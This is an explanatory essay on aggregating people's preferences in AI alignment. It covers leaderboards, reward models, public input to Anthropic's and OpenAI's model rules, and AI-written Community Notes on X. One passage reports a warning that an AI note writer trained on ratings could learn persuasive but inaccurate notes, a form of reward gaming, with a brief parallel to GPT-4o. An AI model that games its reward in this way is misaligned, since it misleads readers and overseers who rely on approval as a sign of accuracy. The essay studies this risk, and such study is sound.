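| Z wins | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers X to Y and X to Z, but Y gets the highest reward because it beats Z every time. By an independent calculation, the fitted rewards predict that Y would beat X in 63% of comparisons, but it wins only 45%. On Arena's scale, Y would be about 92 points ahead of X.

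The theorem applies to whole models as well as single responses. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Arena gives more weight to votes on pairs of models that it shows less often. This makes all pairs count equally, so Arena's ranking is a Borda count over the listed models, apart from the corrections for style and similar effects.

Y is a defensible winner because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% of voters rank X last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda scores favour responses that most people find acceptable, and that critics think the method rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. However, a developer can switch to a different rule without meaning to. Many developers replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice before training, a step that looks like data cleaning. In the example, X would then win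 both of its comparisons outright in the training data and get the highest reward instead of Y.

### Near-duplicate answers

In the example, every voter ranks Z directly below Y, so Z could be a slightly worse copy of Y. Without Z, X would beat Y by 55% to 45%. The developer of Y could therefore take first place by entering a worse version of its own model, without changing any voter's opinion of X or Y.

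This works only if voters notice the difference. Y needs to win more than 65% of its comparisons with Z to overtake X, but it would win only half if the copy were indistinguishable. A single copy would also have little effect on a leaderboard with hundreds of models.

Reward models are more vulnerable, because the responses that raters compare usually come from a language model, which may word the same answer in many ways. Suppose X, Y and Z are answers to one prompt, and Y ranks above X because it beats Z easily. Those wins count for less as the model adds equally good wordings of X, and with nine wordings, X overtakes Y. The number of wordings depends on how the developer samples and filters the responses, so the developer can change which answer wins without asking raters anything new.

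Halpern and colleagues describe a condition that would prevent this. When a near-copy of a response is added, the two should receive almost the same reward, and the rewards of unrelated responses should barely change. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Ariel Procaccia, a co-author of the survey, and his colleagues had already met the condition in 2025 by reweighting the comparisons. The condition depends on a numerical measure of similarity, which the developer would have to choose. A measure that treats the travel assistant's replies C and D as near-copies, because both recommend the cheaper flight, would overlook the ad that distinguishes them.

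### A leaderboard for more than one kind of user

Haghtalab and colleagues object to giving each model a single score. In their example, 60% of users rank six models from a (best) to f (worst), and the other 40% rank them in exactly the opposite order. Arena's method would list them from a to f. Someone in the minority who tried the top three would get the three models they like least.

The researchers then construct a second population in which every user's favourite is a, b or c, but the percentages for every pair of models are the same as before. The same top three would suit this population well. Bradley-Terry fitting gives the same scores for both populations because it does not use information about which votes came from the same person.

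They propose a condition called local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. With three models, the limit is 33%. The top three in the first population fail the condition because 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c. Replacing one of the three with f would fix this.

Their main algorithm builds a list in rounds, each adding models for the users whom the earlier choices served badly. They prove that, for a list of k models, the share of users who would all prefer the same missing model stays below a limit slightly above 16/k. This limit exceeds 100% for a list of ten models, so the theorem guarantees nothing until the list has at least 17. Turning the lists into a full ranking multiplies the limit by at least four, so the guarantee then starts only beyond 64 models.

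The simulations are more encouraging. Haghtalab and colleagues used Arena's data to model a population of users, treating each of the 20 largest prompt categories as a group with its own typical ranking of 20 models. Arena's usual method broke the stability condition for the top five models when users within each group were fairly similar, and also for the top four when they were most similar. Both new ranking methods met the condition for lists of every length. But one person can write prompts in several categories, so the groups may not match real groups of people.

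A leaderboard using this method would need several votes from the same person, with the number roughly proportional to the length of the list, and would have to choose each pair based on earlier answers. Developers would still decide which models to enter and which private results to discard. They would gain a reason to build a model like f, since a model that 40% of users love could reach the top three even if the other 60% dislike it.

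### Rewards that respect agreement

In July 2026, Arena also began ranking models with reward models trained on its votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. The Borda theorem applies to such a reward model only if the model can set each response's reward independently. Real reward models also have to score responses that nobody has compared, so they calculate rewards from features of the text. This can make them violate even unanimity, Arrow's condition that the joint ranking must follow any preference everyone shares.

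Hollender and Kraiczy show how this happens with a single rater. In one case of their example, each response has two features, and the rater cares ten times as much about the second as about the first.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The only rater prefers a to c and c to b. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the others mainly in the first feature, so training puts nearly all the weight on that feature. The reward then ranks b above c, contrary to the rater's preference.

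Disagreements among raters can have the same effect as the limit. If some prefer one response and others the alternative, training keeps the two rewards close, which restricts the weights it can use elsewhere.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for some small neural networks. Their proofs use constructed worst cases, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Under some further assumptions, unanimity does hold for linear rewards if the training comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the compared responses are always equally far apart. Even then, majority preferences can still lose. Hollender and Kraiczy conclude that developers should consider unanimity when they choose what raters compare.

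Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, correct the rewards directly. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and everyone prefers the middle one. A linear reward can only rise or fall as the feature increases, so it can never rank the middle response first. With a weight of 1, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, but adding a correction of 1.001 to the middle response raises its reward to 2.001, above the 2 of the third response.

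Their method finds the smallest total correction that makes the rewards respect every unanimous preference and, if the majority preferences contain no cycles, every majority preference. If there are cycles, it drops some majority preferences to break the cycles but keeps all the unanimous ones. The guarantee holds for any set of raters and any features.

It covers only the responses in the training data, however, because a new response has no correction of its own. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second method that also penalises the uncorrected reward for each preference it gets wrong. On a dataset with separate labels for each rater, the resulting reward violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a reward from ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The second method still has no guarantee for new responses, which are most of what a deployed chatbot produces.

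Requiring majority consistency also changes which model wins. In the earlier example, Bradley-Terry fitting would put Y first, whereas majority consistency would put X first even though 45% of voters rank X last. A developer that requires majority consistency is therefore favoring one group of its users over another, even if it has no preference between X and Y.

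## Public input to a developer's written rules: Anthropic and OpenAI

Ratings and votes record which answers people prefer but not why, and training turns this data into a reward model that users cannot read. A developer can also write its rules in plain language and ask the public what those rules should be. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters.

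In 2023 Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, decided which of their wishes to accept, and changed some of the rules for its products, including ChatGPT. Anthropic's participants had more say over the wording of the rules, but those rules governed only the experimental model.

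### Collective Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method for training a model on written rules. A language model compares two responses to the same prompt according to a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Training then uses the model's choices much as RLHF uses those of human raters. The list of principles is called the constitution. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its chatbot Claude, drawing partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

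For the experiment, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public input into AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company and matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match them by race because they relied on the company's demographic data. After a pilot produced poor data, they also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. These people therefore had no vote, although chatbots may affect them too.

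The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could add statements after voting on 30, or on all the available statements if there were fewer than 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

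The researchers then removed about three quarters of the statements as duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, leaving 275. Most of these removals were routine, but deciding which statements were irrelevant required judging what AI can do. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. Some AI agents can now send messages, so the statement would be relevant to how they should behave.

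### Agreement across groups

Polis sorted the participants into groups by placing them on a two-dimensional map, with people who had voted alike close together, and dividing the map into clusters. It found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to 1,094, and Huang and colleagues don't explain why this is more than 1,002.) The researchers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the groups' levels of agreement:

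GAC = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

The scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, and a statement needed about 0.723 to enter the constitution.

Suppose 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with one statement, while 86% of each group agree with another. The first statement has more support overall, at 88% against 86%, but it fails because its GAC is 0.69. The second passes with 0.74. A statement fails if fewer than 72% of either group agree with it, even if everyone in the other group does.

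*Alignment as Jurisprudence* criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because the smaller group, about a third of the participants, could block a statement on its own. But the formula protects a minority only if the clustering puts its members in the same group. A minority of 14% spread evenly across both groups could lose on every statement.

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which was not based on a theory of how much agreement a rule needs. The researchers wanted the two constitutions to be comparable and thought training was more likely to work if the public one had a similar length. The cut-off was above the median score of 0.70, so fewer than half of the remaining statements passed.

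Huang and colleagues found little polarisation. On the median statement, the shares of voters who agreed and disagreed were about 75 percentage points apart. But many of the statements were very general and so easy to agree with. People who agree that an AI should be respectful may still disagree about whether it should tell a joke about somebody's religion. The researchers acknowledge that agreement on a principle can hide disagreement about how to apply it, and suggest asking people to judge particular cases as well.

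### From the vote to the model

To turn the statements into instructions for training, the researchers merged similar ones and reworded the results to begin "Choose the response that...". Three people did the merging independently and then settled their differences. The researchers tried to change the statements as little as possible.

Merging duplicate ideas affected how much each one counted. Training applies the principles to many comparisons, so an idea that appears several times has more influence. Anthropic's constitution used the word "harmless" six times. The public constitution avoided such repetition because several people might have submitted the same idea without seeing each other's submissions. This was reasonable, but it gave participants no way to make one principle count more than another. Participants also didn't decide what should happen when two principles conflicted, so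 that was left to the model.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and more often described good behaviour than bad. It included a principle that the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and adapt to their needs, which Anthropic's version had not specifically covered. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a policy note with the same title as the paper, argues that public input can reveal blind spots in a model's design, and the lack of a specific principle on disabilities seems to be an example.

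Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. It used the public's principles only in the training meant to make the model harmless, because both models learned helpfulness from the same human ratings. Both also trained on the same harmful prompts, although Huang and colleagues note that prompts chosen to suit the public's principles might have worked better.

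The models performed almost equally well on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. Raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The safety ratings differed by 22 points, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons, but it is unclear which model did better because the paper labels the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

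The emphasis on impartiality had mixed effects. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But on a set of political opinion questions, the public model's answers were less similar to those of Americans of every political leaning than the standard model's were, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model refusing more often to give an opinion. The participants who asked for impartiality may have wanted these refusals, or they may have wanted balanced answers instead. Huang and colleagues did not ask them which they meant.

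None of these tests measured how well the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, points out that nobody had investigated this for models trained with Constitutional AI. The differences between the two models fit the differences between their constitutions, but a principle that won the vote could still have had no effect on the model's behavior.

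The experiment had a small influence on Anthropic's products. In 2024 Anthropic reported adding a principle from this research, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The other public principles did not replace Anthropic's own.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger exercise that August, for which the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

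OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses, explained the ranking, rated some criteria for a good response and could add their own. They did not read the Model Spec or vote on principles. Having people choose between actual answers avoids the problem of everyone agreeing on a vague principle. It also gave OpenAI more control over the options, because it had selected the prompts and generated all the responses.

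OpenAI compared people's rankings with its rules by having a version of GPT-5 rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

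The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of responses, a random ranking would have scored 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how GPT-5 interpreted the rules, so some of the agreement may have come from that training and not from the Model Spec. A different model could have applied the same text differently.

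OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that people would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI expects the researcher-led method to become impractical as the number of participants grows.

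The proposals then went through internal review. The table shows the main decisions, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow political content written for a broad or unspecified audience | Adopted | The existing wording was ambiguous |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Declined | It could enable individualised political targeting on a large scale |
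| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and product development |

OpenAI did not show its final proposals to the participants, so they could not say whether it had understood them correctly.

### A later study with the same crowd

OpenAI returned to the data in January 2026 with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which contains about 15,000 criteria that the participants had rated or written for 986 prompts. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, and the core version has at most four that were popular and compatible with one another.

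The two versions handle disagreement differently. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion that the model should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another that it should give relevant Islamic context. The core version includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core criteria often reflect the dominant views among the participants.

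The full version can also give one person a lot of influence. Each criterion's weight is its average rating, on a scale from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants did not see the criteria that others had written, so each participant-written criterion has only its author's rating. If the author gives it a 10, it has the same weight as a criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average, because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

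The researchers tested the criteria by having 982 people, 685 returning participants and 297 new ones, rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response slightly more than 60% of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons. The scores therefore predicted the crowd's ranking better than individual preferences, and a default based on them would suit some users badly.

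This study produced a public dataset but did not report any changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026, clarifying its rules on relationships with teenagers, handling false premises and describing the model's own capabilities. The release notes entry doesn't mention a new survey. OpenAI's *The Model Spec Feedback* states that the company has closed the form that let anyone comment on the rules.

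### Who can override whom

OpenAI said in its 2025 report that it was less likely to adopt a public proposal the higher the rule stood in its order of authority. *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, an encyclopedia article, lists five levels:

1. Root: fundamental rules that nobody can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets through its own standing instructions.
3. Developer: instructions from a business that builds on the model. (This "developer" is OpenAI's customer, not the company that trained the model.)
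4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults that the model can drop if the context suggests that the user wants something else.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules from defaults that users can change. The model should refuse to help a user make a bomb because a hard rule forbids it. If a user asks the model to make fun of them, it should generally do so, because the rule against abuse is only a default. Users can change the tone of answers without an explicit instruction, but truthfulness and objectivity are stronger defaults that change only if someone explicitly asks.

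Anthropic's current approach is broadly similar. The constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 gives the most authority to Anthropic, then to the businesses that build on Claude, which it calls operators, and then to users. But the order is not strict, because some protections for users apply whatever the operator wants. For example, Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and should give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

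| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the company that trains the model | Hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb | Hard constraints, such as the one against serious help with weapons of mass destruction |
| Open to businesses | Defaults such as tone, format and point of view | Claude's persona, the tasks it accepts and many other defaults |
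| Open to users | Defaults that the business has not restricted | Defaults that the business has not restricted |

Some of OpenAI's hard rules also limit OpenAI itself. It has promised never to use its standing instructions in products such as ChatGPT to deliberately make the model less objective, and it says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue. The promise about standing instructions covers only OpenAI's own products, so it would not apply to the instructions written by, for example, a travel company building on the model.

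OpenAI can also rewrite any of these rules. The blogger thezvi observed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that, after OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in 2025, whoever controlled the top level could change everything below it. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version without a public vote.

### The height of the gate

Both companies' arrangements work as a gate, a rule under which one party excludes some outputs and the other chooses among the rest. In the four-output example, the developer would rule out every output worth less to it than some minimum, and the community would pick its favourite from the rest.

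| Developer's minimum | Outputs that pass | Community picks | Developer's reward | Community's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | D | 0 | 1 |
| Above 0, up to 0.9 | A, B, C | C | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Above 0.9, up to 1 | A, B | B | 1 | 0.3 |

The community chooses freely in every row, but the gate's minimum limits what it can get. It gets C with a minimum of 0.5 and B with a minimum of 0.95. At the highest setting, the gate is the same as the serial dictatorship in the curation game.

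Unlike a weighted sum, a gate doesn't require common units, because the developer compares outputs only with its own minimum and the community compares them only with one another. The result is also never Pareto-dominated if the community has a single favourite among the outputs that pass. An output that was at least as good for both parties and better for one would also have passed the gate, and the community would have liked it at least as much as its favourite, so that favourite would not have been the only one.

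But the developer has a reason to exaggerate. If the agreed minimum is 0.5 and the developer falsely claims that C is worth only 0.4 to it, C no longer passes, and the developer gets 1 from B instead of 0.9 from C. In practice, the developer might present such a claim as a safety objection. Some safety objections are plainly sound, but outsiders often can't check them. OpenAI's review considered risks that the survey data could not show, along with deployment constraints and product changes already under way. Someone reading only the final decision could not tell how much each factor counted.

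The timing of exclusions also matters, because a developer that publishes them before the vote can't tighten them just because it dislikes the result. Anthropic's team set its criteria for removing statements in advance, though applying them still took judgement. OpenAI had general limits in its existing rules and policies, but it reviewed the specific proposals after it knew what the participants wanted.

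When a business builds on another company's model, both companies limit what its users can choose. Suppose the company that trained the model forbids A because it hides the cheaper flight. If the travel company then requires at least 0.95 for itself, only B is left. If it requires at least 0.5, the customer can choose between B and C and will pick C. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes freedom for users a general principle as far as safety and feasibility allow, but a customer's actual freedom also depends on the business that builds on the model.

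### The agenda and the final edit

Even a low minimum helps the community only if the survey includes the right output. Suppose the developer's minimum is 0.5, but its survey offers only A, B and D. People rank D first and B second. The developer rules out D, so they get B. Leaving C out of the survey hurts the community as much as raising the minimum to 0.95 would have. The developer can still truthfully report that it chose the most popular output that met its requirements.

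Participants in Anthropic's experiment had more protection against this because they could propose statements for others to vote on. Participants in OpenAI's survey could not add to the four responses provided. They could write their own criteria, but nobody else voted on those. OpenAI tried to make the four responses represent a range of opinions, and it lists the pre-selected prompts as a limitation because they shaped the feedback.

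The wording of the final rule can have a similar effect. Suppose the public votes for the statement "The assistant should tell customers about cheaper flights". C and D comply, and so does B, because it shows both prices. This excludes only A, so the travel company can choose B, its favourite of the three. If the rule said "The assistant should recommend the cheaper flight", only C and D would comply, and the company would choose C. Both statements might win the same vote, but the first leads to an outcome worth 0.3 to customers and the second to one worth 0.9. An editor who replaced the second statement with the first would weaken the rule and change the outcome without obviously changing what the public had supported.

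Checking the final text with participants would catch many such changes and cost little compared with training a model. OpenAI lists the lack of this check as a limitation.

### Advice and influence

Critics can fairly call both exercises advisory. According to LLMBase's summary of the OpenAI survey, the company keeps final authority. High agreement doesn't answer this objection, because a public that agrees with the existing rules would get the same rules without being asked. Cases where the public and the company disagreed are more informative. For the two unadopted proposals that LLMBase describes, OpenAI kept its existing policy, permanently or for the time being. The change it adopted clarified the rules on political content, and OpenAI might have made it without the survey.

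It doesn't follow that OpenAI should have adopted everything. Someone ranking four replies sees only what each would do for one user. Political messages tailored to individuals might look harmless there and still affect an election if a campaign sent out millions of them. The people who received the messages would have an interest in the rule too, and the ranking task did not ask participants to consider them. But this is also a reason to ask again with the risks explained, and OpenAI agrees that more deliberation is needed before larger changes. If participants still wanted the change after hearing the objection, the company would have to defend its refusal on other grounds. (Whether it should be able to refuse at all is a question about democratic control, which a later section takes up.)

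Both companies released their data, which gives the public some influence even without a vote. Outsiders can look for popular proposals that were dropped during the process, and the full version of CoVal preserves minority views that a summary would lose. Publication makes it harder for a company to claim public support it doesn't have, although nothing obliges the company to respond to what outsiders find.

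A developer can respond to disagreement by having more than one set of defaults. OpenAI's survey report suggests that future work could define several, reflecting different perspectives. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, adapted to the local curriculum and teaching methods. Local versions can suit people better than a global average, but users within one country may disagree as much as the survey participants did.

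The public has the best chance of changing lower-level rules, most of which individual users can already override. Its influence on these rules still matters because many people never change the settings they are given. Suppose the travel company's gate lets through both B and C, and customers can switch between them. If B is the default and only a tenth of customers switch to C, customers' average reward is 0.36. If a consultation persuades the company to make C the default, all customers get 0.9, while the company's average reward falls only from 0.99 to 0.9.

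## AI-written notes that users must approve: Community Notes

Community Notes is a programme on the social network X that lets users make the final decision about which notes appear on posts. Volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The programme began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes too, but only people can rate them. OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the public about general rules and made the final decisions themselves, whereas X's users accept or reject each AI-written note.

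### Who writes and who rates

To take part, a person must have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). New volunteers can only rate notes at first. Their score rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't, and they can start writing notes when it reaches 5, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). This rewards careful raters, but also people who guess the outcome and rate to match it.

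AI writers can't earn a rating score, so X tests their writing instead. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. Of a writer's 50 most recent trial notes, at least 95% must have working links, and software must classify at least 98% as free of harassment and abuse. A separate model predicts whether raters would find the notes helpful, and a writer with too many low scores fails. Of the 65 accounts that started the test, 32 went on to publish notes.

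After that, X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit based on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes that raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by the number of its notes that had a fair chance of a verdict. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and 20% allows 500, so AI writers have a strong reason to produce notes that raters will approve.

People can write notes on any post, but AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have flagged by requesting a note or asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true.

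### How the score works

Raters can mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The scoring software then fits this formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant measures how generous raters are overall, and the rater term measures how generous each one is compared with the rest. The product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note term is the approval that remains after the formula accounts for generosity and shared viewpoints. The software infers raters' viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without being told them, and the inferred viewpoints closely follow the political left and right (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*).

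The basic conditions for showing a note are a note term above 0.4 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose 80 right-wing and 20 left-wing people rate two notes, P and Q. For simplicity, the constant is 0.2, all rater terms are 0, and viewpoints are 1 for right-wing raters and −1 for left-wing raters. Every right-wing rater finds P helpful and every left-wing rater finds it unhelpful. In each group, 40% of raters find Q helpful and the rest find it somewhat helpful, so its average rating is 0.7.

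P's note term (n) and viewpoint (v) must therefore satisfy

0.2 + n + v = 1 and 0.2 + n − v = 0

The solution is n = 0.3 and v = 0.5. For Q, both sides give 0.7, so v is 0 and n is 0.5.

| | Left-wing average | Right-wing average | Average of all raters | Note term | Viewpoint | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

P has the higher average only because most of the raters are right-wing. Its note term would be the same with 50 raters on each side or with 95 and 5. This method is called bridging-based ranking because a note needs support from both sides of a divide. The group-aware consensus in Anthropic's experiment had a similar aim, but it sorted people into separate groups instead of placing them on a continuous scale, as X does.

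The actual software also pulls every note term towards zero. As Li and Bakker explain, this affects notes with few ratings most, because they have less data to counteract it. Suppose the pull is as strong as two extra ratings that add nothing to the note term. Q's note term would then be 0.36 with five ratings, which is too low for X to show the note, and 0.42 with ten, which is high enough. Miller and colleagues report that notes generally need at least ten ratings before X shows them.

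### The worst-off party

P fails because one side rejects it, however much the other side likes it. This resembles a rule from social choice theory that picks the output with the highest reward for its worst-off party. In the four-output example, the lower of the two rewards is 0 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.9 for C and 0 for D, so the rule picks C.

Community Notes doesn't quite follow this rule. In the simplified version above, the note term is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus the constant. A note rated 1 by one side and 0.5 by the other would get a note term of 0.55, higher than Q's 0.5, even though the less satisfied side likes it less than either side likes Q.

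The threshold causes a larger difference from the worst-off-party rule. Suppose A, B, C and D are notes, and the two rows of rewards are the average ratings from two groups of users. The note terms would be 0.3, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.3, respectively. C scores highest, but B also passes the threshold. Raters judge each note separately, so if a writer proposed only B, X would show it, although one group's average rating for it is only 0.3. The worst-off-party rule would compare all four notes and choose C. That rule also always chooses a note, whereas X shows none if none passes, which benefits people who write misleading posts.

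The parties also differ, because Community Notes balances groups of users against each other and the company isn't one of the groups. A developer could adapt the worst-off-party rule by treating itself as one party and its community as the other, but the rule would have the same two weaknesses as a weighted sum. The developer could get B instead of C by claiming that C was worth only 0.2 to it, and multiplying the community's row by ten would also make B the winner.

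### How often users approve AI notes

AI writers' share of the notes X showed rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January, according to the news site Indicator. It later found that eight AI accounts alone had written 50.3% in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator described the accounts as anonymous, but much of this work probably came from SpaceXAI, the company that runs Community Notes and develops Grok. Its own AI writer, called the Community Writer, uses several accounts. Miller and colleagues report that it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown in June 2026. These shares imply that its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be shown as everybody else's.

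Studies disagree about whether users approve AI notes more often than human ones.

| Study and measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| R Street: share of all notes shown | 18.0% | Less than half the AI rate |
| R Street: share shown among notes that got a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Li and Bakker: share shown on the posts their AI writer chose | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker: same, counting only people who rated every note on a post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

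*AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), by the US think tank R Street, covers all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026. Li and Bakker tested one AI writer of their own from November to January and compared it with people writing about the same posts. The comparison in R Street's first row gives AI an advantage, because people can write about any post, including ones hardly anyone sees, while AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged.

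Li and Bakker's first comparison has the opposite problem, because it put AI notes at a disadvantage. Their AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, the human note came first 66% of the time. Human notes then received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. Scores are pulled more strongly towards zero when a note has fewer ratings, which kept the AI notes' scores down. The last row of the table compares notes on the same post that were rated by the same people. AI notes scored significantly higher there, but the difference in how many passed the threshold could be due to chance.

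Individual raters also liked the AI notes more. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among raters in the political centre and smallest, though still present, among right-wing raters.

In June, the Community Writer got a note shown on 8% to 10.5% of the posts it wrote about, depending on the list. R Street reported a higher rate, 18%, but it counted notes rather than posts and included other writers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A fall in the success rate would still make sense, because the Community Writer now covers many posts that few people have flagged.

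### Training writers on the ratings

In June 2025, before any AI writer had joined, Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed training AI writers on the community's ratings. Several of them worked on Community Notes at X. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a reward model to predict how different types of users would rate a note.
2. Combine the predicted ratings into an expected note term.
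3. Train the writer to produce notes for which this number is high.

They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. Unlike ordinary RLHF, it would give a writer a low reward for a note that only one side liked, even if that side had far more raters.

SpaceXAI already uses ratings in several ways, although Miller and colleagues don't describe its training in this much detail. One of its two note-writing models was trained further on what people had found helpful. Other models select the posts that merit a note, reject weak drafts, and delete notes that seem to be failing, sometimes after only three ratings. On the four main lists, the Community Writer submitted a note on only 12% to 30% of the posts it had drafts for. SpaceXAI therefore selects notes before users do, like the developer in the curation game. But these filters are meant to predict what raters will approve, so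 users also influence the first selection through their past ratings.

Li and colleagues warn that a writer trained this way could learn to produce persuasive but inaccurate notes. If 10% of a writer's notes are wrong, and raters approve 20% of the accurate notes but only 5% of the wrong ones, about 3% of the notes shown are wrong. If training then makes the wrong notes as convincing as the accurate ones, 10% of the notes shown are wrong, but the writer's overall approval rate rises from 18.5% to 20%, an improvement by SpaceXAI's main measure. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o.

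Li and colleagues also worry that AI notes will converge on a bland style that offends nobody, and suggest rewarding writers for trying new approaches. The choice of posts could cause a related loss, because a writer will have a better hit rate if it avoids posts where agreement is unlikely, even if those posts need notes most. The longest list of posts includes 73% of those where a human-written note was shown, but only 56% remain after SpaceXAI's filter removes posts classed as unpromising.

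A third risk is that AI writers produce more notes than volunteers can rate. In June 2026, 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. SpaceXAI's filters help, since the Community Writer's notes received only 22% of all ratings but made up 52% of the notes shown. But the filters can't replace volunteers who leave. Indicator reported that 63% of people who began writing notes in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who began in late 2024, before AI writers existed.

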